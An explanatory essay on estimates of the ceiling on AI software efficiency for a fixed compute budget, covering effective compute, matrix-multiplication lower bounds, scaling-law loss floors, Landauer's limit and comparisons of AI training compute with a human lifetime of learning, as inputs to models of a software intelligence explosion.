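# Estimates of the ceiling on software efficiency for a fixed compute budget

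## What a ceiling on software efficiency is

What an AI system can do depends on how much computation its developers use and how efficiently their software uses it. More and faster chips provide more computation, while better algorithms, data and training methods let developers achieve more with the same amount, so a result that once took a large data centre may later take a small one. On fixed hardware, these software improvements must eventually stop. The ceiling on software efficiency, which some papers call the "effective limit" of software, is the most that any software could achieve with a given budget of computation. Nobody knows where this ceiling is, and published guesses differ by many factors of ten.

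### Counting software as if it were chips

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. "Compute" means the computation a developer uses to train or run a system, measured in FLOP. Because the quantities are huge, researchers describe them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

Software is a broad category in this literature. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use the term for every source of AI progress other than additional compute: learning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, the tools developers build around a model, and techniques that have a model reason at length before answering.

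To put all of that on one scale, researchers ask how much extra hardware a software improvement is worth. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, using 10²⁵ FLOP, and then finds a training method that reaches the same test scores with a quarter of the compute. It can now train the old model on 2,500 chips, or use all 10,000 for 100 days to train a better model that would have taken 40,000 chips under the old method. Its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its software has improved by 0.6 OOMs. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gives the general formula for effective compute as the compute efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute.

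The gain in that formula is measured against some older software, so a figure for effective compute means little unless that baseline is known. A radically different kind of learning algorithm could make the scale stop tracking capabilities. If a new algorithm got as much from each doubling of compute as today's algorithms get from a thousandfold increase, capabilities would rise rapidly while efficiency, measured against the new algorithm, hardly moved. Davidson and Houlden allow for a shift of this kind, but their model does not simulate it.

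Headroom is the distance, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), from some starting software to the ceiling. The starting software can be today's or a future system's. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 6 to 16 OOMs, for instance, is measured from a future system that can automate AI research, and they add 3 OOMs when they start a simulation before that point.

### Training a system and running it

A system requires compute once for training and again every time somebody uses it. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level of capability. Runtime efficiency is how little compute it takes to run the trained system at that level.

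Training efficiency and runtime efficiency tend to rise together, though at different rates. They are linked by scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. According to a well-known scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the data in equal proportion. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so a developer with a quarter of the compute should train a model half the size, which takes half as much compute to run. On this basis, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency. The gain would be fourfold if the whole saving came from reducing the model's size. Other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model. Developers can train a small model to imitate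 a large one, remove parameters that contribute little to the output, or store the model's numbers at lower precision.

An OOM of training efficiency thus differs from an OOM of runtime efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses another unit. In it, software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. They assume that training efficiency has doubled about every six months in recent years. They put the doubling time in the simulation's unit at three months, because they judge that access to a more capable model is worth more than a second copy of the old one.

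In the LessWrong forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a commenter objected to "lumping so many things together as a single scalar" and wanted efficiency kept separate from quality at the very least. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) later modeled them separately. In its model, progress runs away only if both improve fast enough, and efficiency shows the lower returns in 80% of the simulated cases. The objection seems fair, but the best-known estimates of the ceiling are single figures based mainly on training efficiency.

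### The same for less, or more for the same

The company in the example could choose between the old model on 2,500 chips and a better model on 10,000. The first option is a downward gain, which means reaching the same capability with less compute. The second is an upward gain, which means reaching a higher capability with the same compute. In the example, the new method was assumed to be worth a factor of four in both directions, but real improvements are often worth more in one direction than the other.

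*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its efficiency gain has no single value. An algorithm whose benefit grows with training compute is called scale-dependent. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in language models were of this type.

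Let B(K) be the minimum compute the baseline software needs to reach capability level K, and let M(K) be the minimum with which any possible software could reach it. The room for downward gains at K is the ratio B(K)/M(K). For a fixed budget C, let K* be the highest capability that any software could reach. The room for upward gains is then B(K*)/C. Since C is roughly M(K*), this is roughly B(K*)/M(K*), the same ratio at a much higher capability. The room for upward and downward gains is equal only if the ratio stays constant as capability rises.

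There is reason to expect that it does not, because downward gains are limited. Davidson and Houlden write that no software will ever deliver the performance of a top human expert on the computing power of a basic calculator. A training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP can shrink by at most 18 OOMs, which would leave a single operation. The real minimum must be far higher, because the system still has to take in examples and store what it learns. Upward gains hold the budget fixed and measure how much compute the old software would need to match the new, which can grow without limit. If the old software's score levels off no matter how much compute it gets, the gain is infinite for any higher score, which is a reason to be wary of taking very large OOM figures literally.

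The standard measurements are of downward gains. For example, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold, or 1.6 OOMs, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. For models from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed for the same capability fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold each year. Ho (2024) points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that what counts as "the same capability" may depend on the choice of benchmark. Downward gains also need not raise the best achievable performance. Chan and colleagues note that reaching 50% on a test could take less compute every year while the highest achievable score stays at 75%.

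A ceiling for a fixed compute budget concerns upward gains, for which there is much less evidence. One of Davidson and Houlden's arguments against very high ceilings was that past gains in training efficiency were far smaller. When a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that those past gains were downward, Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument and knew of no data on upward gains. Davidson suggested getting some by training the best model possible today on the compute budget of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and then using the scaling curves of that time to work out how much compute an equally good model would have needed then.

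### Why some program must be best

Software efficiency has a ceiling because a machine with a fixed memory can hold only finitely many different programs. If each is given the same task, time limit and scoring rule, each has a definite expected score, and at least one has the highest. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* used this fact to define rational behaviour, with chess on a personal computer as the illustration. Eight megabytes of memory are 2²⁶ bits, so the machine can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, a number about 20 million digits long. Far fewer of these play legal chess, and one or more must play best under tournament conditions. The argument requires limits on memory and time, since Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions over unlimited inputs have no fastest program. It doesn't establish how good the best program is, which might be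 barely better than the chess programs of 1995 or far better. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" which program was best. The best program also depends on the machine, the task and the scoring rule. For training, the definition must also specify what the software may contain at the start, because a program that already holds a finished model needs no training.

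### Which ceiling

People who talk about the limits of AI often have different limits in mind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six places where a self-improving AI might level off:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
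- Intelligence per unit of resource may have limits. With perfect algorithms and perfect hardware, our solar system still has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy.
- The hardware paradigm may run out, because the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm may run out, because the best possible neural network could fall far short of what the same compute would support.
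- Training data may run out, or may lack information on many subjects, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
- Progress may stall before any of these, through some limitation in the AI that started the process.

The ceiling on software efficiency for a fixed compute budget is a version of the second limit, with hardware held fixed. The fourth limit is a lower ceiling within it. An estimate that assumes neural networks throughout is an estimate of that lower ceiling, and the two are easily confused. An early stall could keep progress from reaching the ceiling. The limits of intelligence itself matter only if more compute, real or effective, would no longer help.

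The ceiling on software efficiency excludes hardware gains, though there is also a lot of room for those. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate them separately. They find room for about 6 orders of magnitude from better chips, up to a physical limit on the energy cost of erasing information, and about 5 more from making more chips and running them on energy captured on Earth.

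Davidson and Houlden's definition of software includes data, which a commenter on LessWrong found strange. The commenter argued that much recent progress came from working through existing text, and that adding researchers cannot produce another internet's worth of it. Davidson conceded that the treatment of data was among the model's biggest weaknesses, but thought that AI systems with ample spare labour might produce data aimed much more directly at the skills they lacked.

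Ord also doubts the scale itself. Recent progress has relied heavily on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks that a computer can't check, performance may level off even with unlimited effective compute. A system could then remain worse than people at some things even if the ceiling on efficiency were very high.

### Self-improvement on fixed hardware

People are interested in the ceiling mostly because of one scenario, the software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, which Eth and Davidson describe in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and find better software. That software makes them more capable on the chips they already have, so they find further improvements faster. The loop doesn't require new chip plants, which take years to build. Forethought's *Three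 Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and in the standard growth model it keeps accelerating until software becomes infinitely good at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states that the loop must eventually flatten out. Modelers therefore have to add a limit from outside the model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that a more distant limit allows more total progress and a higher peak speed, because progress has more time to accelerate.

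## Limits that mathematics and information theory can prove

Modelers would ideally derive the ceiling on software efficiency from a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm, known or unknown, can do a certain task in fewer than a certain number of operations. That would require a lower bound for the task "train a system to this level of capability", and nobody has defined capability precisely enough to begin such a proof. Theorists do have exact results for parts of the problem, and the most important part is matrix multiplication.

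### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Neural networks store most of what they learn in matrices, and most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices does n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in total. Any method has to produce all n² entries, so the lowest possible exponent is between 2 and 3.

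In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is below 3. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts that Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to use seven. To apply his method to large matrices, a program cuts each matrix into four quarters, treats each quarter as a single number, and multiplies the quarters by the same method. Each halving reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 8/7, which gives an exponent of about 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that decades of refinement lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

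The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n raised to the power 9/4. OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that this exponent is achievable, and another on 24 November that no lower exponent is. The second result surprised specialists more. The best earlier lower bounds were multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which leave an exponent of 2 possible. Aaronson had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). OpenAI wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outside auditors rebuilt the proof from scratch and that it passed two independent checkers.

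Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit recipe for the faster method. It starts from polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Multiplying two polynomials is expensive and adding them is cheap, so Pass encodes the inputs in such a way that c multiplications yield c + 1 complete products and the middle part of one more. The extra part fits into a gap that the others leave empty. Repeating this in many variables turns a small saving into a fixed pattern for multiplying large blocks, which does the job of Strassen's seven-for-eight. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

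3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already slightly better than the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 2.25.

Maier outlines a proof by contradiction of the lower bound. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether a list of words contains a repeat. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough rounds of shrinking would take them below it, so the algorithm cannot exist.

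The schoolbook method needs 16,384³ multiplications, about 4.4 trillion, to multiply two matrices of side 16,384, the width of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. To show how much AI software could still gain, the table compares that with the count each exponent would give, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | Saving at side 16,384 | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 6.5-fold | 0.8 |
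| 2.371 (record before OpenAI's results) | about 450-fold | 2.7 |
| 2.25 (the true value) | about 1,450-fold | 3.2 |
| 2 (the value many expected) | 16,384-fold | 4.2 |

Those constant factors may erase the whole gain. An algorithm that takes C × n^2.25 operations takes fewer than one that needs n³ only if n^0.75 is larger than C. At side 16,384, C would have to be below 1,450. If C were a million, the method would be faster only for matrices with a side above 100 million, which have more than 10 quadrillion entries. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", the field's word for methods whose constants are so large that they help only on impractically large inputs. Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing. Even Strassen's method is hard to use well on AI chips, because it moves more data and loses some numerical accuracy.

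OpenAI's paper also gives a bound without hidden constants. For every n of at least 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 16,384, that is about 1.5 billion, so no exact method of this kind can cut multiplications by more than about 2,900-fold, or 3.5 OOMs. This bound rests on the written proof alone, since the Lean version covers only the exponent.

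So matrix multiplication has a ceiling, at most 3.5 OOMs above the schoolbook method. This ceiling applies to exact products that a program computes by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers. Chips work on bits, and Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that nobody has proved an equivalent bound for circuits that operate on bits. A method that exploited the binary form of the numbers could in principle be faster, although the post calls that unlikely. Neural networks also tolerate rounding, so they may not need exact products.

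A larger gap is that the theorem limits only the compute needed for each matrix product, not how many products a learning method needs or how big they must be. The compute for a training run is roughly the number of products multiplied by the compute for each. Many current models already send each word through only a small part of the network. A method that learned as much from a thousandth of the examples would save 3 OOMs without multiplying any matrix faster, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a method that learned without large matrix products.

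### Computation in general

Aaronson reports a similar result for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes on the order of N log N steps for N data points. OpenAI proved that the best possible method takes about N times the square root of log N. For a million points, log N is about 20, so the best possible method would reduce the number of steps by a factor of four or five, ignoring constants. This ceiling is tight, but it applies to a problem with a rigid algebraic structure.

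For programs that can do anything with bits, theorists can prove much less. The usual model is a circuit of simple gates, each combining two bits into one, and the question is how many gates a problem requires. In 3-SAT, the textbook example of a hard problem, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves that 3-SAT needs at least about 2.4 gates per bit of input. Earlier papers that it cites proved lower bounds between 2.5 and 4.5 gates per bit for other problems, in some cases with a restricted set of gates.

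The matrix proof has improved on this a little. *Go Check Yourself* uses it to show that the number of gates needed to check whether a list contains a repeat grows at least as fast as n × (log n)^η, where n is the input length and η is a positive number that the proof doesn't identify. For long lists, the number of gates must therefore exceed every fixed multiple of n. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) extends a bound of this sort to certain versions of the satisfiability problem. Specialists regard this as a breakthrough because the barrier had stood for a long time.

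Theorists have studied these well-defined problems for half a century, and they can prove only that the problems require slightly more than a constant number of gates per bit. Training a system to do a scientist's work isn't even a well-defined problem. Section 1's argument that some program must be best shows that a ceiling exists, but complexity theory can't yet provide a useful number for it.

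### The floor under prediction error

Information theory offers a different sort of limit. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and measure its error as loss. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

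No model's average loss on a given source of text can be lower than the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to somebody who knows all its regularities. This is because the average loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and that penalty is never negative. More compute, more data or a better algorithm can reduce only the penalty.

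Scaling laws include an estimate of this floor. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the 2022 Chinchilla study, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from using finite data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which gives a total loss of 1.94. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite, and it corresponds to a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

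Training compute is about 6ND, so for any compute budget one can calculate the best split between N and D and the lowest loss it achieves. With that split, the gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Halving the gap takes about 90 times more compute, and cutting it tenfold takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP reaches a loss of about 1.845.

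Suppose somebody invents a better algorithm and uses it to train a model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's effective compute is the compute the Chinchilla method would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Loss the new algorithm reaches | Compute the Chinchilla method would need | Gain in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 1.75 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.7 |
| 1.70 | 6 × 10³² FLOP | 7.8 |
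| 1.691 | 2 × 10³⁹ FLOP | 14.3 |
| 1.69 or lower | no finite amount | infinite |

Lowering the loss from 1.70 to 1.691, an improvement of about half a percent, adds 6.5 orders of magnitude to the efficiency gain. At a loss of 1.69 the gain becomes infinite, though the new algorithm might still be only modestly better at anything people care about.

If 1.69 were exactly the entropy of the text, no algorithm could go below it and the last row would be empty. But the number comes from extending a curve far beyond the models that anybody trained, and other curves put it elsewhere. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and fitted the same formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, and quite different values for the other constants:

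L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

They also found that the original paper's margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. An algorithm that reaches a loss of 1.80 has infinite effective compute under the revised floor but is worth only 1 OOM under the original, even though both floors were estimated from the same underlying data. An older law, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, has no floor, so every gain measured against it is finite.

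The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new to the model. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on fresh text, but that further repetition soon stops helping. They therefore replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data that levels off as repeats accumulate. Under the revised formula, a developer who runs out of text hits a loss floor above 1.69, and an algorithm that learns more from each repetition would show a larger improvement over that baseline than over the original one.

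A ceiling in OOMs thus depends as much on the measure of performance as on the baseline software. Loss on human text is convenient because it is precise, but its floor limits only how well a system can predict what people wrote. A system could prove new theorems or design better chips without getting closer to that floor, and developers now do a good deal of training on tasks that reward success rather than imitation. The floor also varies with the text. Computer code, for example, is more predictable than forum posts, so it has a lower entropy per token.

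Growth models usually track how efficiently AI does research work rather than its loss. Ord observes that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", in which work of the same quality takes less compute. He regards this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because at each point the AI could also put effort into becoming more intelligent. A limit on this kind of efficiency caps how many AI workers of a given quality the chips can run. It may differ from the limit on how good the best worker could be, and neither limit follows from the entropy of text.

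### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The best-known physical limit on computation comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure forces a memory cell that could be in either of two states into one, and the lost information has to go into the surroundings as disorder. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

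Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's limit to estimate the maximum energy efficiency of chips. The limit allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that today's chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 OOMs below that maximum. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, whose every step could run backwards, might in principle do better.

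A data centre that draws a gigawatt for a year could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at today's efficiency and about 10³⁶ at Landauer's limit. What an AI developer could achieve with 10³⁶ FLOP depends on algorithms and has almost nothing to do with Landauer's limit. The two are slightly connected because the number of bits a computation erases depends partly on how the programmer writes it. Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, for example, erases about half as many bits as arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. But the ceiling on software assumes a fixed number of FLOP, so the energy used per FLOP doesn't affect it.

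## AI training compared with a human lifetime of learning

Nobody can prove a useful limit on learning, so researchers compare AI with the most efficient general learner they know of, a human. A person can go from newborn to expert researcher in about 30 years, and their brain does a finite amount of computation in that time. If AI developers need far more computation to produce a system of the same ability, then much better software should be possible, because the brain already runs something like it.

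The usual estimate for a human lifetime of learning is 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The 10¹⁵ figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

### How much computation the brain does

The 10¹⁵ figure comes mainly from a 2020 report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

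Carlsmith put most weight on counting the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which send electrical pulses called spikes to one another through 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. He thinks a typical neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. A simple model of one spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second to compute when each neuron fires gives the same range. Carlsmith guesses that the changes involved in learning fit within it too, and that chemical signals and other slow processes add little.

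Another method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith then had to guess how much of the brain does comparable work, and how much more compute the classifier would need to match human vision. He called these guesses "very made-up". The answer from a similar calculation for the retina depends heavily on how detailed a model of the retina one chooses. Other researchers have compared the flow of signals in the brain with the flow of data in computers, and Carlsmith reports their results without having checked them.

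The table multiplies each estimate by 10⁹ seconds.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Image classifier, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10²² to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Retina as a detector of edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ |
| Neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ |
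| Signal traffic, compared with one 2017-era AI chip | 10¹⁴ or less | 10²³ or less |
| Signal traffic, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

Carlsmith also applied Landauer's limit to the brain. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second, depending on how it does its arithmetic. He doubts that matching the brain takes more than that, but the brain may do nothing that resembles a FLOP, so the bound isn't strict.

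Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of a sufficient budget, which may be larger than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few would do. He also found the reasons for an estimate below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ more convincing than the reasons for one above it. If he is right, the 10²⁴ figure is more likely to overstate what human learning requires than to understate it, and AI is further behind than the standard calculation implies.

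### Subtracting 24 from 28

Davidson and Houlden consider a future AI that can fully automate AI research. They assume that its developer trains it with 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest lab could manage by 2030. They also assume that each FLOP it uses at runtime is as useful for AI research as a FLOP in an expert's brain. Its training would take 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, so it would be 4 orders of magnitude less efficient to train than a person.

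The runtime assumption matters because a developer can trade training compute for runtime compute. If the AI needed a hundred times as much compute as a brain to do an hour's work, comparing only the training budgets would overstate its efficiency. Davidson and Houlden chose parity because it fits their picture of automated research. A lab with 10²¹ FLOP per second can run the equivalent of a million experts at 10¹⁵ each. If it employs 1,000 human researchers, it can replace each with 30 AI copies that think about 30 times as fast.

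They then widen the 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6 to cover uncertainty about both the brain and the AI's training budget. But uncertainty about the brain alone produces that whole range. Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶, which is 2 to 6 OOMs below 10²⁸. If the training budget could also be ten times higher or lower, the range should be 1 to 7. With the neural-network models of the retina, the gap might be as small as −1, meaning the AI would learn more efficiently than a person.

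Two earlier publications put the gap at 5 OOMs. In their February 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues assumed that the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to "GPT-6" would match the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which put GPT-6 at about 10²⁹ FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, used the same hypothetical model. Its main text states that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans", as if this described models of the time, but the supporting footnote applies the figure to GPT-6, and only if GPT-6 is as capable as a human. For GPT-4, the largest model in their calculation that existed at the time, the ratio was about 20.

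OpenAI has since released models named GPT-6, but the name doesn't indicate their training budget. The 10²⁹ figure is based on a pattern that GPT-5 had already broken. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier model in the series was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend.

The growth of the largest training runs across all developers is a better guide. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite growth by a factor of 4.5 a year, which, if extrapolated, would take the largest run to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The 90% confidence interval they report for recent growth, a factor of 1.5 to 11.8 a year, would give a range of 2 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Poleg, in *Frontier training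 compute*, charts Epoch's data up to August 2026 and finds that growth is still exponential, but warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change. Developers have the money for larger runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at a factor of four a year for Anthropic and three for OpenAI, although much of that spending is on running models rather than training them.

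| Training run | Compute | Compared with a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.7 OOMs less |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 OOMs more |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | over 10²⁶ FLOP | at least 2 OOMs more |
| Largest run in December 2026, if the trend held | about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 OOMs more |
| Davidson and Houlden's automated researcher | 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 OOMs more |
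| "GPT-6" as imagined in early 2025 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 OOMs more |

The last column measures an efficiency gap only where the AI is as capable as a person. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about as much computation as a brain does in three weeks, but GPT-2 was much less capable than a person, so the small figure doesn't show that it learned efficiently. It is harder to say how the models of 2026 compare with a person. OpenAI's systems produced the matrix multiplication proofs described in section 2, but when Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

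The gap also depends on how AI reaches human level, because software progress made before that point leaves less room for progress afterwards. The remaining distance to human efficiency is 3 OOMs if better algorithms get AI there with 10²⁷ FLOP, and 5 OOMs if developers get there by scaling up compute to 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Whether a lifetime is the right comparison

Evolution shaped the structure and learning rules of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves all of that out. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to count it by adding up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes to her a total of well over 10⁴⁰ FLOP. If that were part of a person's training, a system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would have used over 12 OOMs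 less compute than a person.

It is reasonable to leave evolution out of an estimate of the ceiling. Evolution's long search resembles the work of AI researchers, including their failed experiments, which isn't counted in a model's training compute either. Evolution also passes on little information. The human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome can specify a learning algorithm and some useful starting assumptions, but it can't list what an adult knows. If the definition of the ceiling lets software start with 125 megabytes of well-chosen code, a human lifetime of learning is a fair benchmark. Finding that code could be very hard, which would slow progress toward the ceiling without lowering it.

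Comparing an AI model with one person makes the gap look larger than it is, because the model knows about more subjects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that by early 2023 the best models had more general knowledge than any living person. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP had the skills of 1,000 different specialists. Training 1,000 people at 10²⁴ FLOP each would take 10²⁷ FLOP, which shrinks the gap from 4 OOMs to 1. This adjustment is too large, since the specialists would all spend much of their 30 years learning the same things, such as how to walk and talk, and a model needs to learn shared material only once.

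Whether to make this adjustment depends on how much broad knowledge helps with the task, and nobody knows how much it helps with AI research. If a developer could leave out irrelevant material, such as Portuguese grammar, without harming the model's research ability, the saving would count as an improvement in software and the full 4 OOMs would stand. If the model is good at research because of its broad knowledge, narrowing its training wouldn't save much, and comparing it with one person understates its efficiency.

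### Learning from less data and learning with less compute

People often say that children learn language from far fewer words than an AI needs. This is a claim about data efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs. The ceiling on software efficiency for a fixed compute budget concerns compute efficiency, or how few operations a learner needs. A learner can be data-efficient without being compute-efficient if it performs many operations on each example.

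Davidson and Houlden assume a person takes in one piece of data per second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. For an AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, the Chinchilla scaling law suggests about 9 trillion parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, or about 180 trillion tokens in total.

| | Person | AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of data | 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per piece | 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹³ |
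| Total FLOP | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ |

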